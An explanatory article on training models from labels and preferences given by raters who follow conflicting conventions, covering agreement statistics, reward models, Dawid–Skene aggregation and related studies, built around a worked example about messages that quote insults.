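# Training one model on labels and preferences from raters who follow conflicting conventions

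## What it means for raters to follow different conventions

Many AI models learn from human judgments. For instance, a company that wants to filter abusive messages pays people to mark a few thousand messages as harmful or harmless. It then trains a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, to mark new messages the same way. These people are called raters (much of the research literature says "annotators"), and each mark is a label. A rater can also be an AI model.

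Raters usually work from guidelines, which are written instructions that define the categories and give examples of hard cases. Guidelines have gaps, and raters fill them with judgment and habit. A convention is a rule that a rater applies consistently when deciding a label, whether or not it is written down. Two careful, competent raters with different conventions can give opposite labels to the same message every time they see it, which makes it difficult to train one model on labels from both.

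### Five raters and 1,000 messages

Suppose five raters each label the same 1,000 messages and agree on 900. The other 100 messages quote an insult to report it, as when someone writes to a moderator, "He called me a worthless idiot in front of the whole group." Three raters (pool A) call these messages harmless because the writer is not insulting anyone. Two raters (pool B) call them harmful because every reader still sees the insult.

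| Kind of message | Number | Pool A (3 raters) | Pool B (2 raters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 300 | harmful | harmful |
| Quotes an insult to report it | 100 | harmless | harmful |
| Everything else | 600 | harmless | harmless |

By A's rule 300 messages are harmful, and by B's rule 400 are. No rater has made a mistake.

Philosophers of language call the underlying difference the distinction between using a word and mentioning it. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, point out that people often have good reason to mention harmful language: to argue against it, to report on it as journalists or researchers, to quote it in a legal filing, or to testify about what happened to them. Pool A's rule keeps the filter from catching any of these mentions. Pool B's rule has the advantage that raters don't have to guess what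 the writer meant.

Published datasets differ in how they label posts that quote offensive language. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), a set of test cases for hate speech detectors, labels posts as non-hateful if they quote hate in order to denounce it. *SemEval-2019 Task 6* (2019), a competition on offensive language, counts a post as offensive if it contains any profanity, so a complaint that quotes a swear word would be labelled offensive. Neither dataset is wrong, because "hateful" and "offensive" are different categories, but a team that pools the two as "harmful" will have conflicting labels for similar posts.

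Raters also don't always follow the written rule. One team in that competition read some of the training data and found tweets with obvious swearing labelled "not offensive". *Duluth at SemEval-2019 Task 6* (2020) suggests that a rater may intuitively want to draw a finer line than the guideline does. The same team found "Dont believe the hype" labelled offensive, which looks more like a mistake.

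### Slips, ambiguity and conflicting rules

A slip is a label that is wrong by the rater's own standard, for example because the rater was tired, misread the message or clicked the wrong button. Slips in bulk are usually called label noise. Only the rater knows what they meant, so one way to find slips is to ask them. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four raters decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, the same raters saw all the reasons again, without names, and judged whether each made sense. A label counted as an error if the raters who gave it no longer accepted any of their own reasons for it.

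Ambiguity is a property of the item. "You people are unbelievable" might be an attack or a compliment, and nobody can tell which without the rest of the conversation. A careful rater could choose either label, and might well choose differently next week.

Raters who follow conflicting rules disagree even though the message is clear to them. Both pools understand that the writer is quoting someone, and each would repeat its own answer if asked again. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of liberal and conservative raters who judge the tone of political content by "consistent but divergent standards".

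Even a very small sample can contain both ambiguous posts and posts that raters judge by different rules. For *Offensive Language and Hate Speech Detection for Danish*, Sigurbergsson and Derczynski (2019) each labelled the same 100 posts as a warm-up, then reviewed the ones they had labelled differently. Some were too vague to judge without context, such as one about sending an unnamed "them" home. Others were mild posts containing a swear word. These were offensive under the definition the two had adopted, but one of them had apparently judged by instinct instead. For such posts, they decided that any profanity makes a post offensive.

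Real disagreements often have several causes. *Beyond Consensus*, a survey by Xu and Jurgens (2026), sorts the causes into those that come from the data, the task and the rater, and notes that they interact. For example, a vaguely worded task leads to inconsistent behaviour among raters. A rough test for different conventions is whether knowing who the rater is helps to predict the label. It helps little if the disagreement comes from an occasional slip or from a message that every rater finds ambiguous. For the 100 quoted insults, knowing the rater is enough to predict every label.

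### Why more labels do not settle it

The standard remedy for unreliable labels is to collect more of them, which works very well when the errors are slips. If each rater slips on 10% of messages, independently of the others, a majority vote of three raters is wrong on 2.8% of messages and a majority vote of five on fewer than 1%. Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 uses the same reasoning. It requires independent errors, and Resnick and colleagues caution that this condition often isn't met in practice.

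Suppose the company applies the remedy to quoted insults, recruiting from a large population in which 60% of raters hold A's rule and 40% hold B's. With five raters per message, the share who answer "harmful" will vary widely from message to message. With 1,000, it will nearly always be within about three points of 40%, and hiring more raters will keep it there. The majority vote also becomes steadier, with "harmless" winning about 68% of the time with five randomly drawn raters and about 98% of the time with 101. But the extra labels measure only the mix of raters. If the proportions in the population were reversed, the vote would become just as steady in favour of "harmful".

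Collecting more labels for ambiguous items usually does not produce agreement on one answer. ChaosNLI, an earlier project cited by Weber-Genzel and colleagues, collected 100 labels for each of some 3,000 items that raters had already disagreed about, and the disagreement persisted on most of them.

Adding messages, like adding raters, does not remove the disagreement. In a collection of 10,000 messages of the same kind, 1,000 would quote an insult, and the pools of raters would disagree on all 1,000.

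### Recording and measuring disagreement

Datasets differ in how much of this disagreement they keep. Disaggregated labels keep every rater's judgment separately, which in the example means 5,000 records, each with a message, a rater and a label. A soft label is the share of raters who chose each class, so a quoted insult gets 0.4 harmful and 0.6 harmless. Most datasets keep only one label per message, typically the majority's. Combining several judgments into one target is called aggregation. Even soft labels lose the information about which raters chose each class. A score of 0.4 would look the same if a different two raters had made a mistake on each message, and only the disaggregated records show that it was the same two people all 100 times.

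To summarise how well raters agree, researchers use a statistic that corrects for chance. An A rater and a B rater agree on 90% of the messages, which is less impressive than it sounds, because two people who mostly answer "harmless" will often coincide without reading a word. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, gives the usual correction for two raters, Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

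Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement. $P_e$ is the agreement to expect if each rater kept the same overall proportions of labels but handed them out at random. The A rater calls 30% of messages harmful and the B rater 40%, so by chance both would say "harmful" on 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 of the messages and "harmless" on 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. That makes $P_e$ = 0.54, and

$$\kappa = \frac{0.90 - 0.54}{1 - 0.54} \approx 0.78$$

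A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

A kappa of 0.78 would probably be accepted, since computational linguists have long treated 0.8 as a guarantee that data are fit for use and 0.67 to 0.8 as tolerable. But kappa depends only on the counts. If the B rater shared A's rule but, through fatigue, clicked "harmful" on 100 harmless messages scattered at random through the collection, the counts would be the same (300 both harmful, 600 both harmless, 100 where only B says "harmful"), and kappa would still be 0.78.

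The two cases affect a model that learns from the labels quite differently, as Reidsma and Carletta showed with a simulation in *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (2008). They generated 3,000 items with known true labels, corrupted the labels in a controlled way, trained a neural network on 2,000 of the items and tested it on the rest. When the errors were random, the network largely ignored them and did better against the true labels than against the corrupted ones. When the simulated rater overused one label, the network learned the overuse. Because the test labels had the same bias, its measured accuracy came out too high, and where the true pattern was weak this could happen even with kappa above 0.8. The simulation is small and artificial, and overuse of a label is cruder than a rule about quotation. Still, the quoted insults share a recognisable feature, which is the kind of regularity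 that learning algorithms find.

Agreement also depends heavily on the instructions raters are given. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) gave the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 raters and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. The group asked whether they personally felt a post was hateful reached 0.20. The group given a short definition of hate speech did no better, at 0.15, and seems to have fallen back on its own views. The group given detailed guidelines reached 0.78.

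### Comparisons and reward models

For language models, raters often compare answers instead of sorting items into categories. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the basic procedure. Developers start with a language model that can follow instructions. Raters see a prompt with two answers and pick the one they prefer. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, usually a language model with an extra output layer that produces a single number for a prompt and an answer. The original language model then answers more prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This is now one of several stages in training a chatbot.

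The link between choices and scores is almost always the Bradley–Terry model. In the form that Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, present, the probability that a rater prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ for prompt $x$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $r$ is the score. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two points 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices that raters actually made as probable as possible. Only differences matter, so adding ten points to every answer would change nothing.

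One way to derive the formula is to assume that each answer has a fixed score, that every comparison adds random noise to that score, and that the rater picks the answer with the higher total. These assumptions fit poorly when raters follow conflicting conventions. Suppose raters compare two summaries of a complaint, one that repeats the insult and one that says only "he insulted her". Raters from pool A might always choose the first because it is more informative, while raters from pool B always choose the second. The formula has one score for each summary and no term for the rater, so it treats a stable difference between people as random noise.

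### From noise to human label variation

The idea of one true value with noise around it is much older than reward models. Xu and Jurgens trace its standard form for labels to a 1979 method by Dawid and Skene. Each item $i$ has a single hidden true label $z_i$, and the label $y_{ij}$ that rater $j$ gives it is drawn from a distribution $p(y_{ij} \mid z_i, a_j)$, where $a_j$ describes how reliable that rater is. The model attributes all disagreement to unreliable raters, so it has to treat one of the pools as mistaken about the quoted insults.

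Assuming a single correct answer is sensible for a question like "Does this image contain a bird?". Objections grew as researchers turned to questions like "Is this comment toxic?". Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, called the single correct answer an "antiquated ideal" and proposed to measure the range of reasonable interpretations across a crowd. Plank (2022), in *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation*, supplied the term "human label variation", which has since spread. She defines it as "plausible variation in annotation", as distinct from errors such as slips of attention. She prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all hold. She also urged researchers to publish disaggregated labels when aggregation was still the most common practice.

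Plank's term deliberately covers ambiguous items, uncertain raters and people who hold different standards. A conflict of conventions is the kind of variation in which each rater's answer is predictable. A defensible label can still be unsuitable for some purposes. Röttger and colleagues argue that dataset builders should decide in advance whether to record different beliefs or encode one of them. A platform with a written policy that allows people to report abuse needs labels that follow pool A's rule. Pool B's labels would be no use to it as training targets for the 100 quoted insults, however carefully the two raters had worked.

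## How much disagreement is error and how much is a difference of standard

Raters in real datasets disagree because of slips, ambiguous items and conflicting rules, and researchers cannot tell these causes apart from the labels alone. They investigate by asking the same raters to label items again, by reading the disputed items and judging the cause, or by fitting a model to each rater's labels and inspecting the resulting rules.

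### Asking the same rater twice

The simplest test is to give raters an item they have already labelled. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) took 50 items that the original raters had disagreed about from each of four datasets. The tasks covered offensive language, sentiment, whether one sentence follows from another, and whether a word refers to something. Sixteen crowdworkers labelled all the items twice, two weeks apart. They repeated their own earlier answer 74.2% of the time, while two different raters gave the same answer 66.7% of the time.

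Together, the two figures give an estimate of how much disagreement is due to chance. If all the raters applied one standard and differed only by chance, they would agree with each other as often as with their own earlier answers. By that reasoning, chance accounts for about 26 of the 33 points of disagreement between raters, and lasting differences between people account for the other seven or so. The estimate is rough because the items were unusually contentious and raters who remembered their earlier answers would seem more consistent than they are. The gap between self-agreement and agreement with others was widest, at 14 points, for judging whether one sentence follows from another, which is usually considered an objective task. It was only six points for offensive language. In the five-rater example, an A rater and a B rater agree with themselves on every message and with each other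 on 90%, so conventions explain the whole gap.

Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to use the same comparison to sort individual items. An item would count as subjective if steady raters disagreed on it, and as ambiguous if unsteady raters did. To check this, two researchers classified the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their classifications did not match the measured pattern, and their agreement with each other scored only between 0.02 and 0.47, depending on the task.

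Raters can also decide later that their own label was wrong. When Weber-Genzel and colleagues showed raters their own reasons again, they found errors in their own labels on 188 of 500 items (37.6%). Other raters rejected labels on 258 items, but a rater who follows a different convention may reject a label that the rater who gave it would still defend.

Raters can change their answers for reasons other than carelessness. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) describes an expert who divided three Sumerian myths into episodes and assigned each episode one of seven narrative functions. The expert did this three times, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. Although the expert had designed the categories, the kappa between runs was only 0.17 to 0.29. In two of the myths, many of the changes followed a pattern in which the same function began one step earlier or later than before.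 This is a single reader, so the case only illustrates the possibility.

A more serious problem with repeat judgments is that they can't distinguish a rater who has misread the instructions from one who follows a defensible convention, because both will answer consistently.

### Reading the disputed items

The comparisons used to train chatbots rarely include repeats, so Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied the disputed items themselves in two datasets of paired chatbot responses. In MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs, four raters judged each pair and either marked one response as slightly or significantly better or declared a tie. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five raters scored each response for helpfulness from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues treated a one-point difference in scores as a slight preference and anything larger as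 a significant one.

They counted a pair as diverging if raters disagreed about which response was better, leaving out pairs where every rater had declared a tie or expressed only a slight preference. That gave 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Agreement over all pairs was low, with kappas of 0.268 and 0.389. (These are weighted kappas, which penalise a disagreement more heavily the further apart the two answers are.)

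The team drew up a list of ten causes from 100 diverging pairs per dataset. One pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Request open to more than one reading | 20% | 22% |
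| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| What the chatbot says it can do | 4% | 4% |
| Mistakes in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than error, and that factors such as length, complexity and unclear requests influence more than 75% of them. The most common cause is a difference in length. For example, when a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one response is 356 words long and the other is 53. An example of an unclear request is "Pretend you are a postgresql server", where one response describes itself as a server and the other imitates a command prompt.

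Three of the authors tested the list by coding 50 new pairs from each dataset. Their agreement on the exact set of causes gave kappas of 0.59 and 0.58, and a measure that gives credit for overlapping sets gave 0.68 and 0.62. They agreed much more than the two researchers in *Consistency is Key*, perhaps because it is easier to see that one response is longer than to identify something as "subjective". The coders had also developed the list themselves, which may have helped them agree.

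The conclusion about error is weaker than it looks, though. The last row of the table counts mistakes in the responses, which some raters missed or took less seriously than others. The ten causes don't include rater inattention. If a tired rater picked the 53-word answer at random, a coder would still attribute the disagreement to length. So the coding shows what raters could reasonably have disagreed about. Finding out whether they did would require checking whether the same raters keep choosing the shorter answer. MultiPref's 189 raters labelled about 225 examples each, which is probably enough to try this.

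Coding the disputes also misses differences that don't show up in the labels. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) studied the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and found that raters chose the same label for very different reasons in about 13% of its data.

### Unstable answers that look like values

In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that some apparent differences in values come from people who have no settled opinion, which is nearly the opposite of Zhang and colleagues' view. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Survey researchers have known about this problem since 1964, when Philip Converse reported that people asked the same political questions months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers.

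Ghafouri and colleagues' most direct evidence comes from PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot replies. They found 44 cases in which a rater gave the same exchange scores at least 15 points apart on separate occasions. One rater gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. They judged that 25 of the 44 cases reflected no real opinion and 14 reflected an opinion put together on the spot. Because they examined only inconsistent cases, we can't tell from these shares how common either problem is.

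They also tested rewording, using PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 raters scored prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. Three pairs of prompts made what the authors considered the same request in different words. A rater's two scores were within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. One rater gave 100 and 0 to two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

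The headline result uses a different measure. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy. For each rater $a$ and theme $t$, they divided the variance of the rater's scores within the theme by the variance to expect in a random set of that rater's scores of the same size:

$$\text{inconsistency}_{a,t} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_{a,t}}{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_a^{\text{rand}}(t)\big]}$$

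A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across random prompts, which the authors read as a sign of weak or absent preferences. Raters with higher ratios gave lower harm scores, with a correlation of −0.65. The more consistent half of the raters scored prompts 13.19 points higher on average than the other half.

The difference matters when only a few people rate each prompt. In a simulation, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took a majority vote on whether the prompt was harmful. Drawing only from the consistent half of raters, instead of from everyone, changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it on 11. They estimate that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

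However, this ratio does not compare two answers to the same prompt, and a perfectly consistent rater can score badly on it. Suppose the 300 abusive messages and the 100 quoted insults form one theme, and count "harmful" as 1 and "harmless" as 0. A rater from pool B calls all 400 harmful, so the variance and the ratio are both zero. A rater from pool A calls 300 harmful and 100 harmless, for a variance of 0.75 × 0.25 ≈ 0.19. A random set of that rater's labels would have a variance of about 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The ratio is therefore about 0.9, close to the value of 1 that supposedly indicates no real preference, even though the rater would give every message the same label again.

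The A rater also calls fewer messages harmful. A convention that draws a finer distinction can therefore produce both a high ratio and lower harm scores, even when the rater's answers are stable. It's unclear how much of the −0.65 correlation arises this way, but filtering out raters with high ratios could remove a legitimate convention along with the careless answers. The repeated greetings and the reactor prompts are better evidence that some answers are unstable.

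Ghafouri and colleagues accept that consistency checks have limits. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive, and both can be entirely consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether filtering raters would improve a reward model.

### Inferring each rater's rules

Another approach looks for consistent differences across all of a rater's labels. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses a statistical model to separate variation due to items, individual raters and particular pairs of raters. In its case study, much of the disagreement came from stable tendencies of individual raters and from pairs who consistently agreed or disagreed. That is good evidence that raters follow different conventions, but it doesn't show what those conventions are.

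Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, try to recover the rules raters follow. They want to tell whether raters disagree because they misunderstood the task, because the guidelines are unclear, or because they hold different values. One of their examples of an unclear guideline is a ban on "offensive language" that doesn't say whether quoting such language for educational purposes is allowed. Much the same gap divides pools A and B.

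They began with raters that were themselves language models: five models released in 2024 and 2025, which marked chatbot responses about drugs, weapons and banned substances as safe or unsafe. Each pair of models disagreed on 10–20% of the responses. To find out why, the researchers built what they call an annotator policy model for each rater:

1. A language model lists the words and phrases in a safety dataset that bear on safety. After merging similar ones, the researchers had 483 concepts, such as "ammunition".
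2. Software marks which concepts are present in each text, about ten on average. It records only that a text mentions a weapon, say, and not whether the mention is harmful.
3. A simple model learns to predict one rater's labels from the concepts. In one version each concept can add weight towards "unsafe" but never towards "safe". In the other the model is a list of rules, and a text is unsafe if it matches any of them.
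4. The researchers compare two raters by listing the concepts or rules that appear in one policy model and not in the other.

In one test, researchers instructed one model rater, "Alice", to treat weapons as safe and another, "Bob", to treat drugs as safe. The concepts found only in Alice's policy model all concerned drugs, and those found only in Bob's all concerned weapons. The researchers also edited unsafe texts to remove the concepts that a policy model relied on. The rater's new label usually matched the policy model's prediction, although some edits only added a disclaimer.

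These checks matter because the policy models make many errors. The weighted version mispredicted 18–27% of the five raters' labels on drugs and weapons, which is at least as often as most pairs of raters disagreed with each other. A large difference like the one between Alice and Bob is clear, but a subtle one could have arisen by chance when the models were fitted.

Oesterling and colleagues then studied human raters, using 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had each judged. The raters were told to judge only the chatbot's response, but some raters' rules showed that they were marking a conversation as unsafe whenever the user said something harmful, even if the chatbot had responded safely. Others marked a response as unsafe if it changed the subject instead of refusing, or if it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The researchers class the first habit as a misunderstanding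 and the other two as gaps in the guidelines. Asking raters to judge the same conversations again would not expose any of the three, because the raters would apply the same rule each time. The policy model reveals such a habit, but someone still has to read the instructions to decide whether it is a mistake.

### When several answers are acceptable

Sometimes raters disagree only because the question forces them to choose. Suppose four raters find both answers in every pair acceptable, and each picks one by tossing a coin. They will split on seven pairs out of eight on average, and the data will appear to be full of opposing preferences. Letting raters declare a tie helps, if they use the option.

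In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysian participants to mark each chatbot response as acceptable or not, instead of forcing them to choose one. The 107 prompts covered local and often sensitive topics. Three people judged each prompt, and each person saw three responses. In 225 of the 321 sets of judgments (70.1%), the person accepted more than one response. On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two responses won majority support. One example in the paper is the year of Malaysia's independence, where 1957 is right for the Federation of Malaya and 1963 for the formation of Malaysia.

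The 79% figure is weaker evidence of consensus than it seems, because participants accepted 65% of all the responses they saw. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support. The study does show that people often find several responses good enough, which is hidden when they are forced to pick one. They may still like one better, and a forced choice would capture that.

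Forcing raters to choose a single label distorts the data more in some tasks than in others. In *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), raters deciding whether one sentence follows from another could select several labels, but 83% of responses contained only one. Most of the variation in that task was between raters who each settled on one label but chose different ones.

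### When each item has only one label

Many teams have only one label per item, so they cannot make any of these comparisons directly. Suppose the company had split the 1,000 messages among its five raters, giving each 200, including 20 quoted insults. The data would contain 60 quoted insults marked harmless and 40 marked harmful. With one label per message, the company couldn't measure agreement and could easily mistake the 40 harmful labels for errors. It would need a record of who labelled each message to see that the same two raters gave all 40.

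A small extra sample is enough to find a conflict as regular as this one. If all five raters label the same 50 messages, about five messages will quote an insult, and the raters will split three to two in the same way on each. Each rater should also relabel some messages they have already labelled. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest at least 15–20 repeats per rater, with 20 or more other items in between. Twenty repeats give only a rough estimate for one person, since someone who repeats 75% of their answers on average could easily score between 55% and 95%. But they are enough to spot a rater who is answering at random, and pooling them across raters gives a steadier figure to compare with agreement between raters. With 20 repeats each, the shared sample and the repeats add 350 labels, or 3.5% of the number needed to label 10,000 messages once.

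Messages on which raters stand by opposite answers deserve a close reading. If the guidelines settle the matter, one side has misread them and needs correcting. If the guidelines do not cover the case, as with quoted insults, the company has to decide what it wants the label to mean.

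## Combining several raters' labels into one

A standard classifier learns from one label per message, but the company in the example has five for each. Every sensible way of combining them gives the same label on the 900 messages where the raters agree, so the choice of method matters only for the 100 quoted insults, where it determines whose rule the classifier learns.

### Majority vote and weighted vote

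With three A raters and two B raters, a majority vote labels every quoted insult "harmless", so the combined labels match pool A's.

Counting all raters equally is a poor idea when some are much better than others. Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010) worked on software that flags possible tumours in medical scans. In *Learning From Crowds*, they give the example of one expert who is outvoted by several novices who all make the same mistake.

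A weighted vote counts the labels of accurate raters more heavily. If raters err independently, the two labels are equally common, and each rater is equally accurate on both, the best weight for a rater who is right with probability $p$ is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. A rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. One 90% rater therefore outweighs five 60% raters, whose weights add up to 2.03.

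To set the weights, the company has to know how accurate each rater is. It could include test messages with known answers, but whoever writes the answers for quoted insults has to choose one of the two rules first. Without test messages, the problem looks circular, because the company needs the true labels to judge the raters but has to rely on good raters to find those labels.

### The Dawid–Skene model

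Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate the correct labels and each rater's error rates at the same time. In one of their examples, which Walter and Irwig (1988) describe in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, five anaesthetists rated the same patients' fitness for surgery on a four-point scale, with no list of correct answers to check their ratings against.

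The model describes each rater by a confusion matrix, a table of how often the rater gives each label to items of each true kind. The entry $C^{(j)}_{kl}$ is the probability that rater $j$ gives label $l$ when the true label is $k$. With only two labels, two numbers are enough. Sensitivity is the share of truly harmful messages that the rater calls harmful, and specificity is the share of truly harmless messages that the rater calls harmless. The model also has a number $\pi_k$ for the share of all items whose true label is $k$. The probability of all the observed labels is

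$$P(y \mid \pi, C) = \prod_i \sum_k \pi_k \prod_j C^{(j)}_{k,\,y_{ij}}$$

where $y_{ij}$ is the label that rater $j$ gave item $i$. The sum runs over every possible true label because nobody knows which one is right.

The aim is to find the values of $\pi$ and $C$ that make the observed labels as probable as possible. The expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm does this by alternating two steps:

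1. **Expectation step.** Use the current values to calculate the probability $\gamma_{ik}$ that item $i$ has true label $k$:

$$\gamma_{ik} = \frac{\pi_k \prod_j C^{(j)}_{k,\,y_{ij}}}{\sum_{k'} \pi_{k'} \prod_j C^{(j)}_{k',\,y_{ij}}}$$

2. **Maximisation step.** Treat those probabilities as fractional counts and recalculate each rater's confusion matrix and the share of each label among $N$ items:

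$$C^{(j)}_{kl} = \frac{\sum_i \gamma_{ik}\,\mathbb{1}[y_{ij}=l]}{\sum_i \gamma_{ik}}, \qquad \pi_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \gamma_{ik}$$

Raykar and colleagues start from the vote shares, so a message that two of five raters call harmful begins with a 0.4 probability of being harmful. Each round of the algorithm leaves the observed labels at least as probable as before, and the algorithm stops when its estimates stop changing. It can stop at a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall, so users often try several starting points.

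An annotation model can overturn a majority vote. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives an example in which two raters choose category 1 and one chooses category 2. Only 20% of items belong to category 1, the two raters who chose it often do so wrongly, and the third rater is more accurate, so the model gives category 1 a probability of only 0.11. The model also handles raters who answer without looking well. If a rater says "harmful" equally often whatever the true label is, their answers cancel out of the calculation.

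These methods work well when raters share one standard and make errors independently. Suppose all five raters follow A's rule, but three of them mislabel 5% of messages and the other two mislabel 30%. Majority vote gets 1.6% of messages wrong. The best weighted vote, which here is the majority label among the three careful raters, gets 0.7% wrong. Given 1,000 messages, Dawid–Skene can learn roughly the right weights without prior information about which raters are careful.

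Passonneau and Carpenter used the model on a harder task, choosing the dictionary sense of a word in a sentence, with up to 25 crowdworkers per item. Trained annotators had agreed poorly on some of the words, but for most items the model gave one sense a much higher probability than the others. Those probabilities depend on the model's assumptions being true. The labels cost less than half as much as the conventional approach.

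### What happens to the quoted insults

Applied to the five raters, the algorithm has two solutions that matter.

If A's rule is correct, 300 messages are harmful, 700 are harmless, and the A raters label all of them correctly. The B raters find every harmful message but appear to mislabel 100 of the 700 harmless ones, so their specificity is 600/700 = 0.857.

If B's rule is the truth, 400 messages are harmful and 600 are harmless. The B raters are then perfect, and the A raters appear to find only 300 of the 400 harmful messages, a sensitivity of 0.75.

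Both solutions are fixed points, meaning another round of the two steps changes nothing. We can compare them by the probability each assigns to the five labels on each kind of message. For each solution, the table omits raters who are perfect under it, because they contribute a factor of 1.

| Kind of message | Number | If A's rule is true | If B's rule is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 300 | 0.3 | 0.4 × 0.75³ ≈ 0.169 |
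| Quotes an insult to report it | 100 | 0.7 × (1/7)² ≈ 0.0143 | 0.4 × 0.25³ ≈ 0.00625 |
| Everything else | 600 | 0.7 × (6/7)² ≈ 0.514 | 0.6 |

Taking the natural logarithm of each probability, multiplying by the number of messages and reversing the sign gives the negative log-likelihood, measured in nats. Lower is better:

$$\text{A's rule: } 361.2 + 424.8 + 399.0 = 1{,}185.0$$

$$\text{B's rule: } 533.8 + 507.5 + 306.5 = 1{,}347.8$$

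The labels are more than 10⁷⁰ times as probable under A's rule as under B's, a difference of 163 nats. The algorithm also reaches A's rule quickly. Starting from the vote share of 0.4, the probability that a quoted insult is harmful drops to 0.09 after one round and 0.0007 after two. The algorithm would reach B's rule only if that probability started above 0.75.

So the final labels are the same as with majority vote, but they are now treated as nearly certain, and two of the raters get low scores. A company that used these scores to decide whom to rehire could lose two people who had made no mistakes.

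The outcome also doesn't depend on which rule is better for the filter. With three B raters and two A raters, the scores would be 1,472 for A's rule and 1,123 for B's, and the A raters would get the poor marks. With two of each, the scores would be 1,185 for A's rule and 1,123 for B's, so B's rule would win without a majority of raters.

### What later versions add

Xu and Jurgens list many extensions of the model. Some give each item a difficulty, so a mistake on a hard item counts less against a rater. Such a model could treat the quoted insults as hard items and penalize the B raters less, but it would still estimate one true label for each item.

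MACE, a widely used method from 2013, assumes that a rater either gives the true label or "spams", meaning that they answer from habit regardless of the item. It can reproduce the solution above exactly by treating each B rater as someone who spams on one message in seven and always says "harmful" when spamming.

Raykar and colleagues train the classifier while estimating the labels. They replace the fixed share $\pi$ with the classifier's prediction for each item, then retrain the classifier on the updated probabilities in every round. Text features can help correct random slips, because a mislabelled message usually resembles correctly labelled ones, but they don't resolve the conflict here. Even if the classifier could recognise all three kinds of message perfectly, the method would still select A's rule, by 574 nats to 675. The method lets users specify in advance that they trust a particular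 rater, so the company can favour B's rule if it has already decided to.

Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, tested several of these methods on simulated data. They created 500 items, each with two possible labels, and 150 raters, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority. The groups held opposite views on a chosen share of items. Raters also answered at random some of the time, and each item received five labels. Majority vote, Dawid–Skene, MACE and two other methods all recovered the majority's labels well, but they recovered the minority's less well as the share of disputed items grew. This is unavoidable, since a single label can't match both groups when they disagree.

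MACE's estimates of how often each rater answered carefully had a correlation of only 0.58 with the truth, compared with 0.81 for NUTMEG, which takes each rater's group as input and estimates a separate true label for each group. Ivey and colleagues warn that someone using a traditional method could mistake good raters who systematically disagree for poor ones.

### The assumption that fails

These methods normally assume that raters err independently given an item's true label. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains that, under this assumption, a rater's answer depends on the item only through its true label. If A's rule gives the true labels, a quoted insult and a message about the weather are both "harmless", so the methods assume a B rater is equally likely to get either wrong.

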